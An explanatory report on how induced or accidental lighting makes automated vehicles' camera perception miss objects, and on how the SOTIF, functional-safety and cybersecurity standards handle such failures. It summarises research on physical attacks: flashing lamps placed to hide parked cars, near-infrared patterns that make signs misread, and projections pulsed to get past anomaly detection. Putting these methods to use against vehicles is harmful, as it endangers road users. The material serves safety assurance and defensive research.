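# Safety and security assurance for deliberately induced perception failures in automated driving

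## Camera perception, hazards and the three assurance standards

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, within stated conditions, while switched on. It detects other road users through sensors, usually including cameras, which strong or flickering light can disturb. Manufacturers argue, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe and, separately, that it is acceptably secure against people who want it to fail. The car industry has separate standards and analyses for safety and security. If someone sets up a light to make a vehicle miss an obstacle, the case seems at first to concern both.

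Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h at night towards a parked car that sticks out into the traffic lane. A light is flashing beside the parked car. While it flashes, the vehicle's camera software stops detecting the parked car, and the vehicle does not slow down. The light may come from a police car on duty, a strobing sign that a shopkeeper bought to attract customers, or a device placed there by someone who worked out that it would make vehicles of this kind miss the parked car. The camera may well record the same flicker in all three cases. This report uses "induced lighting" to mean light that a person places, aims or modulates to make a vehicle's perception fail.

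The police car is the best documented of the three. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with the Autopilot feature engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Using lamps from AliExpress and Amazon, they found that flashing emergency lights could make standard detection software stop detecting a car. They had no access to Tesla's own detectors, and they note that investigators had already named driver distraction as a primary cause, so the lights are only a plausible contributor to those crashes. They also describe how an attacker could use the same lamps deliberately, either running them at random places and times to catch passing vehicles or switching them on as a particular car approaches. The paper compares this to Rowhammer, a weakness in computer memory chips that attackers turned into a way of compromising whole machines.

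### From the image to the brakes

Engineers often describe a vehicle's software as a chain of sensing, planning and acting. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides sensing into smaller steps. Sensors (typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) produce raw data. Perception software turns the data into a world model, which is mostly a list of objects around the vehicle and their current states. The planner uses that list to choose a path and a speed, which the steering and brakes carry out. In this arrangement the planner has no image to check the list against, so if a parked car is missing from the list, the planner computes a path as if the lane were empty.

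A world model can be wrong about an object's state (a speed estimate that is too low), its class (a pedestrian listed as a cyclist) or its existence. The street scene shows an error of existence, specifically a false negative, in which the system misses a real object. In a false positive, it detects an object that is not there.

False negatives of this kind often begin in the object detector, the program that searches each camera frame for objects such as cars and people. Modern detectors are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. For each candidate object, the network outputs a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards candidates that score below a fixed threshold. The score is learned, so detections scored 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten.

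Some systems add a tracker that links the detector's outputs from one frame to the next, so the planner receives each car's path instead of unconnected boxes.

A small example shows how these parts can fail together. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the camera delivers ten frames a second, the threshold is 0.50, and the tracker adds an object to the world model only after three detections in a row, a rule meant to keep out momentary ghosts. With the light off, the parked car scores about 0.93 in every frame and enters the world model within a third of a second. With the light on, the scores run like this:

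| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the parked car | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection at threshold 0.50? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The detector finds the car in half of the eight frames but never in three consecutive frames, so the planner never receives the detection. Eight frames last 0.8 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 11 metres. If the pattern repeats, the vehicle travels another 11 metres without the planner receiving the detection.

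Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would put the car on the list, because frames 5, 6 and 7 would all count, but it could also cause false braking. Suppose a reflection on the wet road looks faintly like a car and scores a steady 0.45. The software discarded it at the old threshold, but at the new one it enters the world model, and the vehicle brakes hard for nothing with traffic behind it. Feldman and colleagues report this trade-off for real detectors: lowering the threshold keeps more true objects but also lets in more false ones. A more sophisticated tracker might do better than the crude rule above, but none of the three existing trackers they tested on one detector made up for the detections lost to the flashing.

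### Hazard, risk and who is driving

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains how ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on faults, defines safety in terms of risk, and risk in terms of harm. Harm is physical injury or damage to persons, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk that people judge unacceptable in its context by valid societal moral concepts. A "safe" vehicle can therefore still carry some risk, and deciding when that risk becomes unreasonable is partly a moral judgement.

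A hazard is a potential source of harm. In ISO 26262 the harm comes from malfunctioning behaviour, and in the later ISO 21448 it comes from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. On the dark street, the hazard is that the vehicle fails to brake for an obstacle in its lane. The light and the low score are steps leading to that hazard. This distinction matters because all three causes lead to the same hazard, and a given collision is equally severe whichever one caused it. The causes differ in probability, the other component of risk. A manufacturer can at least try to count how often its vehicles pass police cars or strobing signs, but how often they pass a lamp that someone has set up against them depends on what that person decides to do, perhaps after reading about the weakness.

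The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and light, in which the manufacturer designed the system to operate. A manufacturer can sometimes deal with a weakness by narrowing the ODD, for example to exclude heavy snow. That works badly for flashing lights, which can appear mid-trip without warning. Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle without a human driver must enforce its own ODD and have an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event takes it outside that domain. To respond to a flashing light, the vehicle would first have to recognise that its camera view had become unreliable.

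How much depends on camera perception varies with the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) sorts driving automation into six levels by how they divide the dynamic driving task between the human and the system. The definition of that task reproduced by ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, covers all the real-time operational and tactical functions of driving in traffic, but excludes strategic ones such as choosing where to go.

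| Level | Division of the driving | Who should catch the missed car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver |
| 1 | Support for steering or speed, under continual supervision | The driver |
| 2 | Support for steering and speed, under continual supervision | The driver |
| 3 | Automated driving in defined conditions; a human drives after an alert or an evident malfunction | The system, until it raises an alert |
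| 4 | Automated driving in defined conditions; no human needed to reduce risk | The system |
| 5 | Automated driving wherever humans can drive | The system |

Levels 3 to 5 are ADS. The last column applies the levels to the street scene and is not part of the taxonomy. SAE International says the taxonomy is not a safety standard. Level 3 is awkward here because the human takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction, and a vehicle that has silently dropped a car from its world model may give neither. *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation ...* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4, where there may be nobody in the driving seat.

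The evidence on light comes largely from lower levels of automation. Of the seven commercial systems that Feldman and colleagues recorded with, five were Level 1 and two were Level 2. At those levels the human remains the driver, even when neglecting that role. Regulators have examined the same division of roles. Koopman and Widen describe an investigation into a driver-assistance system after at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall was based on a pattern of crashes, not a specific, reproducible defect. In those crashes, the system did too little to enforce its ODD and to keep the driver's attention on the road. The part of the remedy that concerns driver attention is unavailable when there is no human driver.

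An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. An assurance case that deals only with safety is called a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, limits a safety case to a given application in a given environment. A safety case might claim that the vehicle reliably stops for stationary cars on city streets at night, split this into claims about darkness, rain and glare, and support each with test results. If nobody writes a claim about hostile light, the case can look complete but contain no evidence about such attacks.

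### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

Three standards divide up what can go wrong, largely by where the trouble comes from.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against harm from faults. In *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues list the standard's main targets as random hardware faults and systematic faults, which developers introduce by mistake. Diagnostics, monitoring and redundancy deal with random hardware faults, while rigorous development and testing deal with systematic faults.

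ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a performance limit that can lead to hazardous behaviour even when nothing is broken. The driving condition that activates it is called a triggering condition. The standard applies to automation from Level 1 to Level 5, especially where the system relies on complex sensors and algorithms to perceive its surroundings.

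ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning. Its central analysis involves identifying threats and rating how feasible each attack is.

On the dark street ISO 26262 has little to work on. The lens scatters bright light, as lenses do. The camera chip records the flare correctly, the computer multiplies its numbers correctly, and the network returns 0.22 because that is what its training makes of such an image. A diagnostic routine would find every part in order. A second camera of the same type behind the same windscreen would probably give a similar score, since redundancy of that sort guards against one part breaking and here no part has. Had a failing memory chip produced the eight scores in the table, the case would belong to ISO 26262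 without argument. (A lens that years of use have scratched, and that flares more for it, sits somewhere nearer the border.)

The missed police car is hard to classify as a malfunction under ISO 26262 because nobody can write down the design intent precisely enough to test against it. The standard defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or as unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent, and the designers surely intended the vehicle to see parked cars. But Hoss and colleagues report an argument from earlier work that ISO 26262 assumes developers can specify all of a system's functions, while for a perception system they can give little more than a set of training examples. No document states which of all possible flare-streaked images must score above 0.50, so an engineer can see that the outcome is bad but can't point to the requirement that the detector breached. This is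 much of the reason the industry needed ISO 21448. The police car and the shopkeeper's sign both fit that standard easily, because in each case an ordinary road condition activates a performance limit.

The person with the lamp fits the standards less well. The lamp exploits the same weakness in the detector as the police car exposes, which is a reason to apply SOTIF. Yet ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from the scope of ISO 21448, along with deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. An attacker would normally fall under cybersecurity engineering, and Skoglund and colleagues count sensors among the things that make an ADS open to being fooled. But this attacker only puts a lamp on a pavement, without touching any software, network or electronic part of the vehicle.

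A company's security and safety processes can both exclude a case like this. When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings to Tesla, the company replied that adversarial changes to the environment lay outside its bug bounty programme, under which it pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The programme's rules don't show how Tesla's engineers treat the problem internally, but they do show that a company can define a security process in a way that excludes the lamp on the pavement. If the safety process also excludes deliberate acts, nobody has to produce evidence about the lamp. This raises the questions of whether SOTIF covers the third cause and, if it does not, or not fully, what a manufacturer must add.

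## How light makes perception fail, by accident and by design

### Emergency lights and the confidence score

The invented scores for the parked car in the street scene imitate measurements that Feldman and colleagues made from real recordings. They fitted emergency lighting to a car and filmed it for 60 seconds, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. They recorded with a smartphone and seven driver-assistance products, which were a Tesla Model 3, a system identified only as "manufacturer C", and five cheaper units from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They ran four common object detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on every frame and plotted the score for the car over time.

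The score stayed fairly steady in most recordings with the lights off, but it swung up and down when they were on. With the lights on, SSD's score sometimes fell below 0.4 in footage from both the driver-assistance cameras and the phone. In the starkest example, from the Tesla's camera, SSD gave the car 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in one with them on. The researchers chose the first frame at random but don't say the second was random too, so the pair shows how far a score can fall but may not be typical.

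Flare from the beacon causes the failure by spreading across the picture and changing the colours of the pixels that show the car. Training data also contains too few such scenes. The researchers found that a well-known driving dataset of 100,000 images lacked night pictures with emergency lights switched on.

They also checked that the score was changing with the lamp and not with something else in the scene. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into the frequencies it contains, showed a peak at about 1.3 cycles a second in the scores of all four detectors, but only while the lights were on. A light sensor pointed at the lamp produced a peak at the same frequency, and it is hard to explain that match any other way.

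Some lights disrupted detection far more than others. The researchers tried 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue lamp set and seven from a red-and-blue one. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN still gave the car a score of at least 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With the red-and-blue set, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. In a separate test, single-colour lamps made the scores unstable whatever their colour, so colour alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two sets. The effect also appeared with cars of different colours and from every viewing angle they tried.

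The effect was worse in darkness. A camera five metres from the car recorded it ten times, 15 minutes apart, as daylight faded. When the light meter read 160,000 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), the lowest Faster R-CNN score was 0.95. In full darkness it was 0.59. Despite this large drop, a system with a threshold of 0.50 would still have detected the car.

Across five distances from 3 to 30 metres, the average score was best at 10 metres and worse both closer and further away. Close up, the light saturated the picture. Further away, the car took up so little of the frame that the light hid it. In the worst frames at both 3 and 30 metres, Faster R-CNN found no car. The 30-metre result matters more for driving, because a gentle stop from 50 km/h takes about 32 metres at a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared.

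Staged recordings of one or two cars are limited evidence, and the researchers also ran the detectors on YouTube footage of real emergency vehicles. YOLOv3's scores averaged 0.50, with about half above 0.5. Faster R-CNN's averaged 0.63, with 71% above 0.5. These videos have no matching footage with the lights off, so poor picture quality or small, distant vehicles could account for some of the low scores.

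Feldman and colleagues treat the phenomenon as a safety issue if the light is there by accident and a security issue if someone put it there on purpose. When they made artificial training images for a countermeasure, they drew the beacons at random places in the scene, such as in a tree or on the ground, to represent an attacker's lamp. Because the effect varies between patterns, an attacker can choose the one that works best, whereas a vehicle that passes police cars by chance meets whichever patterns the police use. The researchers tested only patterns built into products on sale, so an attacker might achieve a stronger effect than any they measured.

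### The Tesla crashes

The 16 collisions that prompted this research happened between 2018 and 2021, according to *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, says in the article that they suspected the lights because ambulances, police cars and fire trucks differ in shape and size, so the type of vehicle seemed unlikely to be the reason that Teslas hit them.

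This is a fair reason to run an experiment, but besides having flashing lights, those vehicles also stop in places where other vehicles rarely do, such as a live traffic lane beside an earlier accident. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often Teslas on Autopilot approached stationary vehicles without flashing lights in similar positions, and how often they hit them.

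The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, spent three years on the investigation that ended in the recall over driver attention. An NHTSA spokesperson told WIRED that the agency knew of some driver-assistance systems that had responded badly in scenes with flashing emergency lights. She did not name the systems or say that the lights were the cause.

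Feldman and colleagues answer the question of whether their phenomenon explains the crashes with "We do not know." They had no footage or logs from the crashes. They also point out that Tesla vehicles combined camera data with data from sensors that flare does not affect, such as radar and ultrasonic sensors. If flare did hide a fire truck from the camera, they still don't know why the radar didn't lead the car to brake.

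### Glare and blinding

A person who wants a vehicle to miss something can copy the police car's emergency lights. Other deliberate uses of light are less like what a vehicle meets on an ordinary road, and the least unusual of them is brighter light. Each pixel on a camera chip can register only so much light before it saturates and reads as white. Cameras often respond to a bright scene by shortening the exposure, which darkens everything else in the picture. A low sun does this to cameras every day, and the emergency lights had a similar effect at three metres.

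*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, and the defences against them. In some of this work, strong light disrupts depth estimation, in which software judges from an image how far away things are. Such an error could make a vehicle brake or drift for no reason. Another experiment found that a single roadside flashlight could corrupt the detailed road map that software builds as the vehicle drives. A third technique uses a laser to distort the image so that the vehicle misreads a traffic light.

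Aiming is the main practical difficulty. Zhang and colleagues list alignment and aiming as problems for laser, strong-light and infrared attacks. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues add in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that an attacker must keep the light on the lens of a moving car to blind its camera. Blinding also removes the whole picture instead of one object. A vehicle is more likely to notice a white frame than a clear, plausible frame from which one parked car is missing, and it can then at least slow down. For an attacker, the flashing lamp on the pavement avoids both drawbacks, because nobody has to aim it and the rest of the street stays visible.

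### Projected and displayed images

Light can also mislead a detector by forming an image. A camera records a projected or displayed stop sign in much the same way as a metal one, and a detector that judges each frame by appearance has no direct way to tell them apart. The image can be a recognisable object that isn't there, or a computed pattern cast onto a real object, such as a sign, so that the network misreads or misses it.

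Some of the researchers behind PaniCar tried the first version several years earlier. Feldman and colleagues recall hiding a stop sign in a digital advertisement for a few milliseconds, which made a Tesla Model X with Autopilot engaged stop in the middle of the road. This was a false positive, the opposite error from missing the car, and it shows that even an image lasting milliseconds can have an effect. An ordinary shop sign would not do this by accident, but a video advertisement that happened to include a road sign might come close.

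The best-known example of the second version is SLAP, published in 2021, which uses a projector to cast a computed pattern onto a traffic sign. Zhang and colleagues note that it switches the projection on and off in short bursts to get past software that looks for anomalies. Zimmer and colleagues compared their own infrared method with SLAP digitally, on 100 images of stop signs. Their method fooled the classifier every time, which they describe as on par with the results published for SLAP. They point out that a projector's obvious weakness is its easily noticed light. Daylight also interferes with the projection. Zhang and colleagues describe one projector attack that is meant to slow the camera software down rather than fool it, and that depends on dark surroundings.

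### Infrared patterns that people cannot see

Attackers can use infrared light to keep people from seeing the attack. The chips in most digital cameras respond to near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red end of what people can see. A filter can block it, but Zimmer and colleagues report that many carmakers leave the filter out because it adds cost, worsens the camera's performance in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. The camera can then record light that no pedestrian or driver could report. Infrared attacks are also the least like ordinary road conditions. Roads have infrared sources, but a pattern computed to change how a network classifies a sign does not occur by accident.

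In their study, presented at a security conference in February 2026, they cast such a pattern onto a traffic sign. In the camera's picture, the infrared light shifts the sign's colours, mostly in the red channel, while the pattern's blocks keep their normal appearance. A search program tries different arrangements of blocks and keeps the changes that push the classifier's scores towards the wrong answer. The attacker therefore needs access to the scores but not to the inside of the network. To make the attack work outdoors, the program also optimises over changes in brightness, position and angle.

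The attacker may not need the target model's scores. Patterns computed on one sign classifier fooled a different one in 56% to 77% of digital tests. In tests with two detectors, patterns meant to hide a sign from one also worked on the other in about 93% of cases.

For the physical tests they prepared ten patterns for each of five goals. They first filmed the signs with a stationary camera, indoors and in a parking lot, and then drove past the signs at two speeds, starting 30 metres away. All the indoor tests succeeded. The outdoor results, in per cent, were:

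| Effect on the sign | Stationary camera | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| Any sign read as some other sign | 100 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Sign not detected | 100 | 79.8 | 85.7 |

The stationary figures count patterns, so 90 means that nine of the ten worked, while the driving figures count individual video frames. This is why a moving camera can appear to do worse than a stationary one in the first two rows. For safety reasons, the researchers drove no faster than 30 km/h, so the results are not direct evidence about the 50 km/h of the street scene.

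The attack weakens as ambient light increases. In digital tests on German signs, the method made speed limits look like the lowest limit in 96% of cases in near darkness, 41% at 4,000 lux and under 5% at 5,000 lux. Hiding a sign was less affected by light and still worked in 56% to 85% of cases at 5,000 lux, depending on the detector. The outdoor tests were done at about 1,000 lux. Direct sunlight is far brighter than these test conditions (the PaniCar daylight recordings reached 160,000 lux), so there is evidence for the attack only at night, at dusk or in deep shade. Headlights made no significant difference in the tests.

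Zimmer and colleagues assume a vehicle that relies on vision alone and whose camera has no infrared filter. They tested research models, not a carmaker's software, and fooled them only about traffic signs. Such errors are serious because a vehicle that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit may enter a junction without slowing. But the success rates are not evidence about parked cars, which are larger and have no standard flat face to cast a pattern on. The tests also didn't measure what a vehicle would have done, because nothing in them was connected to the brakes.

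### From a fooled detector to a collision

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks against the AI in automated vehicles and defences against them. Only about a quarter of the evaluations measured the effect on driving. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7%. Work on drones, by contrast, almost always included such tests. The survey attributes much of the difference to cost and danger, because a suitable vehicle costs around $250,000 and the experiment is meant to make it crash.

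To see whether this mattered, Shen and colleagues took three published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors and rebuilt them in a driving simulator with a complete chain from camera to control. They tested the attacks under 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. The attacks alter the sign's surface and involve no light, but they cause the same kind of error as missing the car.

The three attacks fooled the detector about as well as their inventors had reported. One hid the sign from it in more than 90% of frames within the last ten metres. But two of the attacks did not make the vehicle run the stop sign in any of the 45 combinations, and the third succeeded only at 10 miles per hour, the slowest speed tested.

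The tracker made the difference by keeping the sign in the world model after the detections stopped. The vehicle had already detected the sign from further away, before the attack took effect. Trackers are designed to retain objects in this way because real objects often disappear briefly behind a lorry or in shadow. They delete an object only after it has been missing for some time.

A hypothetical example shows why speed matters. Suppose the camera delivers ten frames a second, the attack hides the sign over the last ten metres, and the tracker deletes an object after 15 missed frames in a row. At 30 miles per hour, a vehicle that did not brake would cover those ten metres in about 0.75 seconds, or seven frames, so the tracker would still be tracking the sign when the vehicle arrived. At 10 miles per hour, it would take 2.2 seconds, or 22 frames, and the tracker would delete the sign before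 the vehicle arrived.

This result and PaniCar's, in which three trackers failed to make up for the detections lost to flashing lights, could both hold for the same software because the experiments measured different things. PaniCar measured the tracker's output scores frame by frame, and these kept fluctuating. Shen and colleagues measured whether the vehicle stopped. A tracker can output a poor score in one frame and still keep the object in memory. What the vehicle does then depends on how its planner treats an object that the tracker has kept but the detector has not recently confirmed, and neither experiment establishes that for a commercial system.

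For one of the attacks, detection results in the simulator had an average correlation of 0.75 with results from 20 physical drives. This is decent support for the camera part of the simulation, but the comparison didn't test the braking.

Errors can also disappear at stages other than tracking. Zhang and colleagues trace errors through the whole vehicle with a diagram in which each point is an error in one component and each arrow carries a condition for the error to reach the next. Two experts separately drew the diagram for each attack, then reconciled their versions. For the parked car, the error would spread roughly as follows. The lamp causes flare, and the detector misses the car. If the detector misses it for enough frames, the tracker loses it or never picks it up. If no other sensor restores it, the world model is wrong. If the car is close and in the vehicle's path, the planner's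 resulting mistake ends in a collision. If any of these conditions isn't met, the error does no harm on that occasion.

Continuity, meaning how reliably an attack works from one frame to the next, matters a lot in these diagrams. Zhang and colleagues give their top continuity rating only to attacks that succeed in at least 90% of frames. By that rule, three of the five infrared results at 30 km/h would miss the top rating, while the two that change speed limits would reach it. In the most consistent infrared video, the classifier gave the attacker's answer in 162 of 163 frames. A tracker that remembers earlier sightings is little help against such an attack, because those sightings are wrong too.

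Tracking helps a vehicle avoid missing a real car, but it can also help an attacker. If an attack makes the vehicle detect a nonexistent object in only some frames, the tracker may fill the gaps, making the vehicle more likely to brake for it.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor, is the other main obstacle. Camera flare doesn't affect radar or lidar readings, so the parked car may stay in the world model. How much this helps depends on which sensor the software prioritises when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack that interferes only with lidar but makes the lidar result override the others, and another that uses a specially shaped object to fool camera and lidar together. Neither uses visible light on a camera, but they show that adding a second type of sensor doesn't guarantee correct perception. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation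 in the survey, researchers had tried only four against a system with sensor fusion.

Whether a perception failure causes a crash also depends on the planner and the scene. Missing a car 200 metres away matters little if the detector recovers it at 100 metres, but a shorter failure at the point where braking should begin may be enough to cause a crash. The same lamp could be harmless on an empty street but deadly where a van in the next lane leaves no room to swerve. These hand-drawn diagrams give no probabilities for such outcomes. They also assume separate modules for detection, tracking and planning, so they do not cover vehicles in which one network turns images directly into driving commands.

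The PaniCar recordings and the infrared drives therefore do not measure crash rates, and a low crash rate in a simulator would not show that the detector is sound. The split-second stop sign is the only light effect here shown to have made a real car brake, and the car stopped for something that did not exist.

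## What the SOTIF process does with a hazardous light

A carmaker's engineers who have read the PaniCar results may want to know whether their own robotaxi would stop for the parked car beside the flashing police car. ISO 21448 sets out a series of activities for finding out and for dealing with the answer. It also defines terms that divide the path from light to collision into more parts than everyday language does.

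### From a light to a collision

ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. ISO's example is a specification that omits an uncommon road sign, which the system then cannot process properly. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor's limited range, that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way. Either kind may instead leave the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, certain kinds of misuse.

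The missed car probably involves both a performance limit and an incomplete specification. The network scores the car poorly through flare, and the specification was incomplete if the requirements for the training pictures did not call for night scenes with emergency lights. A better detector or an extra sensor can make up for the performance limit, but a gap in the requirements may keep producing weak detectors until somebody corrects it.

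Such weaknesses are common. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) studied over 2,500 disengagements of automated driving during testing that companies reported to the Californian authorities for 2021. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did.

A triggering condition is a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Several conditions can act together, as darkness and the beacon do here. ISO names lighting as part of a scene, and Fu and colleagues give glare as an example of a triggering condition. Engineers call a condition a potential triggering condition until someone has established that it can start the reaction.

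ISO defines misuse as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". It does not separately define "reasonably foreseeable", but the words limit this to misuse that a manufacturer can predict from ordinary human behaviour. Direct misuse can itself be a triggering condition, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the vehicle fails to stop at a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the consequences of the vehicle's error worse without causing it. For example, a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 system does not cause the camera to miss an object, but cannot brake when it does. ISO also allows for misuse by other road participants, but a police officer who switches on a beacon at an accident is not misusing it.

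In the police-car case, the beacon in the dark is the triggering condition, and it activates the detector's weakness with flare. The detector leaves the parked car out of its results, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. The vehicle does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains that such behaviour becomes a hazardous event when it occurs in conditions that can lead to harm, such as a stopped vehicle in the lane ahead. Harm follows if nobody gains control in time. If a working radar would have detected the car, the camera's weakness is dangerous only when combined with a weakness in the radar, and ISO calls such a weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

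### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A police beacon that hides a parked car from the detector | A parked car under an ordinary street lamp |
| **Unknown** | A flash pattern that nobody has tried, and that hides the car | A new type of street lamp that nobody has tried, and that has no effect |

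*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal of SOTIF as evaluating and reducing the risk in the two hazardous areas. Engineers shrink the known hazardous area by changing the vehicle until it can handle the scenario. They shrink the unknown hazardous area by discovering what is in it, and each discovery enlarges the known hazardous area until they fix the problem. Reading about PaniCar is such a discovery for a manufacturer that had never thought about beacons.

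Nobody can list all the scenarios in the unknown area, so a manufacturer has to argue about its size. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) quotes the standard's test, which is whether the likelihood of encountering an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small". ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

### Specifying the function and rating the hazard

The activities take up nine clauses of the standard. This table draws on the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

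| Activity (clause) | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the function (5) | Intended use, planned sensors and software | Specification and design, including the ODD |
| Identify and evaluate hazards (6) | Specification | Hazardous behaviours, with their severity and controllability; acceptance criteria |
| Find insufficiencies and triggering conditions (7) | Hazardous behaviours, system design | A list of both, and a decision on whether the function needs changing |
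| Modify the function (8) | Risks that the engineers judged too high | A changed specification, which goes back to clause 5 |
| Plan the tests (9) | Acceptance criteria | Test methods and validation targets |
| Evaluate known scenarios (10) | Potentially hazardous scenarios found so far | Test results and an estimate of the remaining risk |
| Evaluate unknown scenarios (11) | Test plan, complete vehicle | Evidence about risk from scenarios nobody had listed |
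| Decide on release (12) | All the records so far | A safety argument and a recommendation |
| Monitor in the field (13) | Experience from vehicles in use | New problems to evaluate and resolve |

For the police car, the work starts with a description of where the vehicle will drive, called the operational design domain (ODD). *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives a sample ODD for motorway functions, with numbered lines for road type, air temperature (−20 to 50 °C), wind, road grip and top speed (130 km/h). No line concerns light, understandably, since the paper's subject is a planner that receives a finished list of objects. The robotaxi's engineer would have to write something like "City streets, day and night, up to 50 km/h, including streets where emergency vehicles have their lights on". If the last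 part were left out, the robotaxi could still meet police cars, but the people who test the detector would have no requirement to test against.

To identify hazards, the engineer takes each intended behaviour and considers how the vehicle could depart from it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". The relevant departure here is "no braking for a stationary vehicle in the lane". It does not mention light because the engineer considers only what the vehicle does at this stage and examines the causes later.

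The engineer next decides whether the behaviour needs further analysis. Betschinske and colleagues explain that it can be set aside if each hazard it leads to is either generally controllable or harmless. A collision at 50 km/h is not harmless, and a robotaxi may have no driver to control the hazard. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that this risk evaluation ignores exposure, meaning how often the situation arises. An engineer therefore can't dismiss the missed car at this stage by arguing that police cars with their lights on are rare.

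Severity depends on how long the vehicle fails to brake. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated this for a vehicle approaching a stationary one at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The moving vehicle plans to brake gently and stop five metres short, but can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. During an interruption, it stops braking and may speed up again.

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
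|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 km/h | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 37 km/h | S2 |
| 3.57 to 7.83 s | 54 km/h | S3 |

S0 stands for no injury and S3 for the most severe injuries. These are worst cases, because timing matters as well as duration. In one of their examples, two interruptions totalling four seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, but a single badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds caused the same impact. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that ISO's basic model lacks this idea of an error sequence. One missed frame has no effect, but if the invented scores from the dark street were repeated all the way to the parked car, the vehicle would never brake and would hit it at full speed.

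The table's severity classes refer to belted people in the front seats of the moving vehicle. A police officer standing behind the parked car has no belt or bodywork for protection, so the engineer should probably assign S3 to much shorter interruptions.

Finally, this activity sets the acceptance criterion, which defines when the risk is low enough to count as reasonable. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, or a principle, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For the robotaxi, an engineer might require that it collide with stationary vehicles no more often per kilometre than human drivers do on the same streets. Betschinske and colleagues describe a worked example in the standard for emergency braking systems that brake for no reason. It calculates the average distance between rear-end collisions by dividing the total distance that vehicles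 drive in a year by the number of those collisions. The system may not brake wrongly more often than human drivers have those collisions, and the manufacturer can add a safety factor to make the limit stricter.

### Finding the triggering condition

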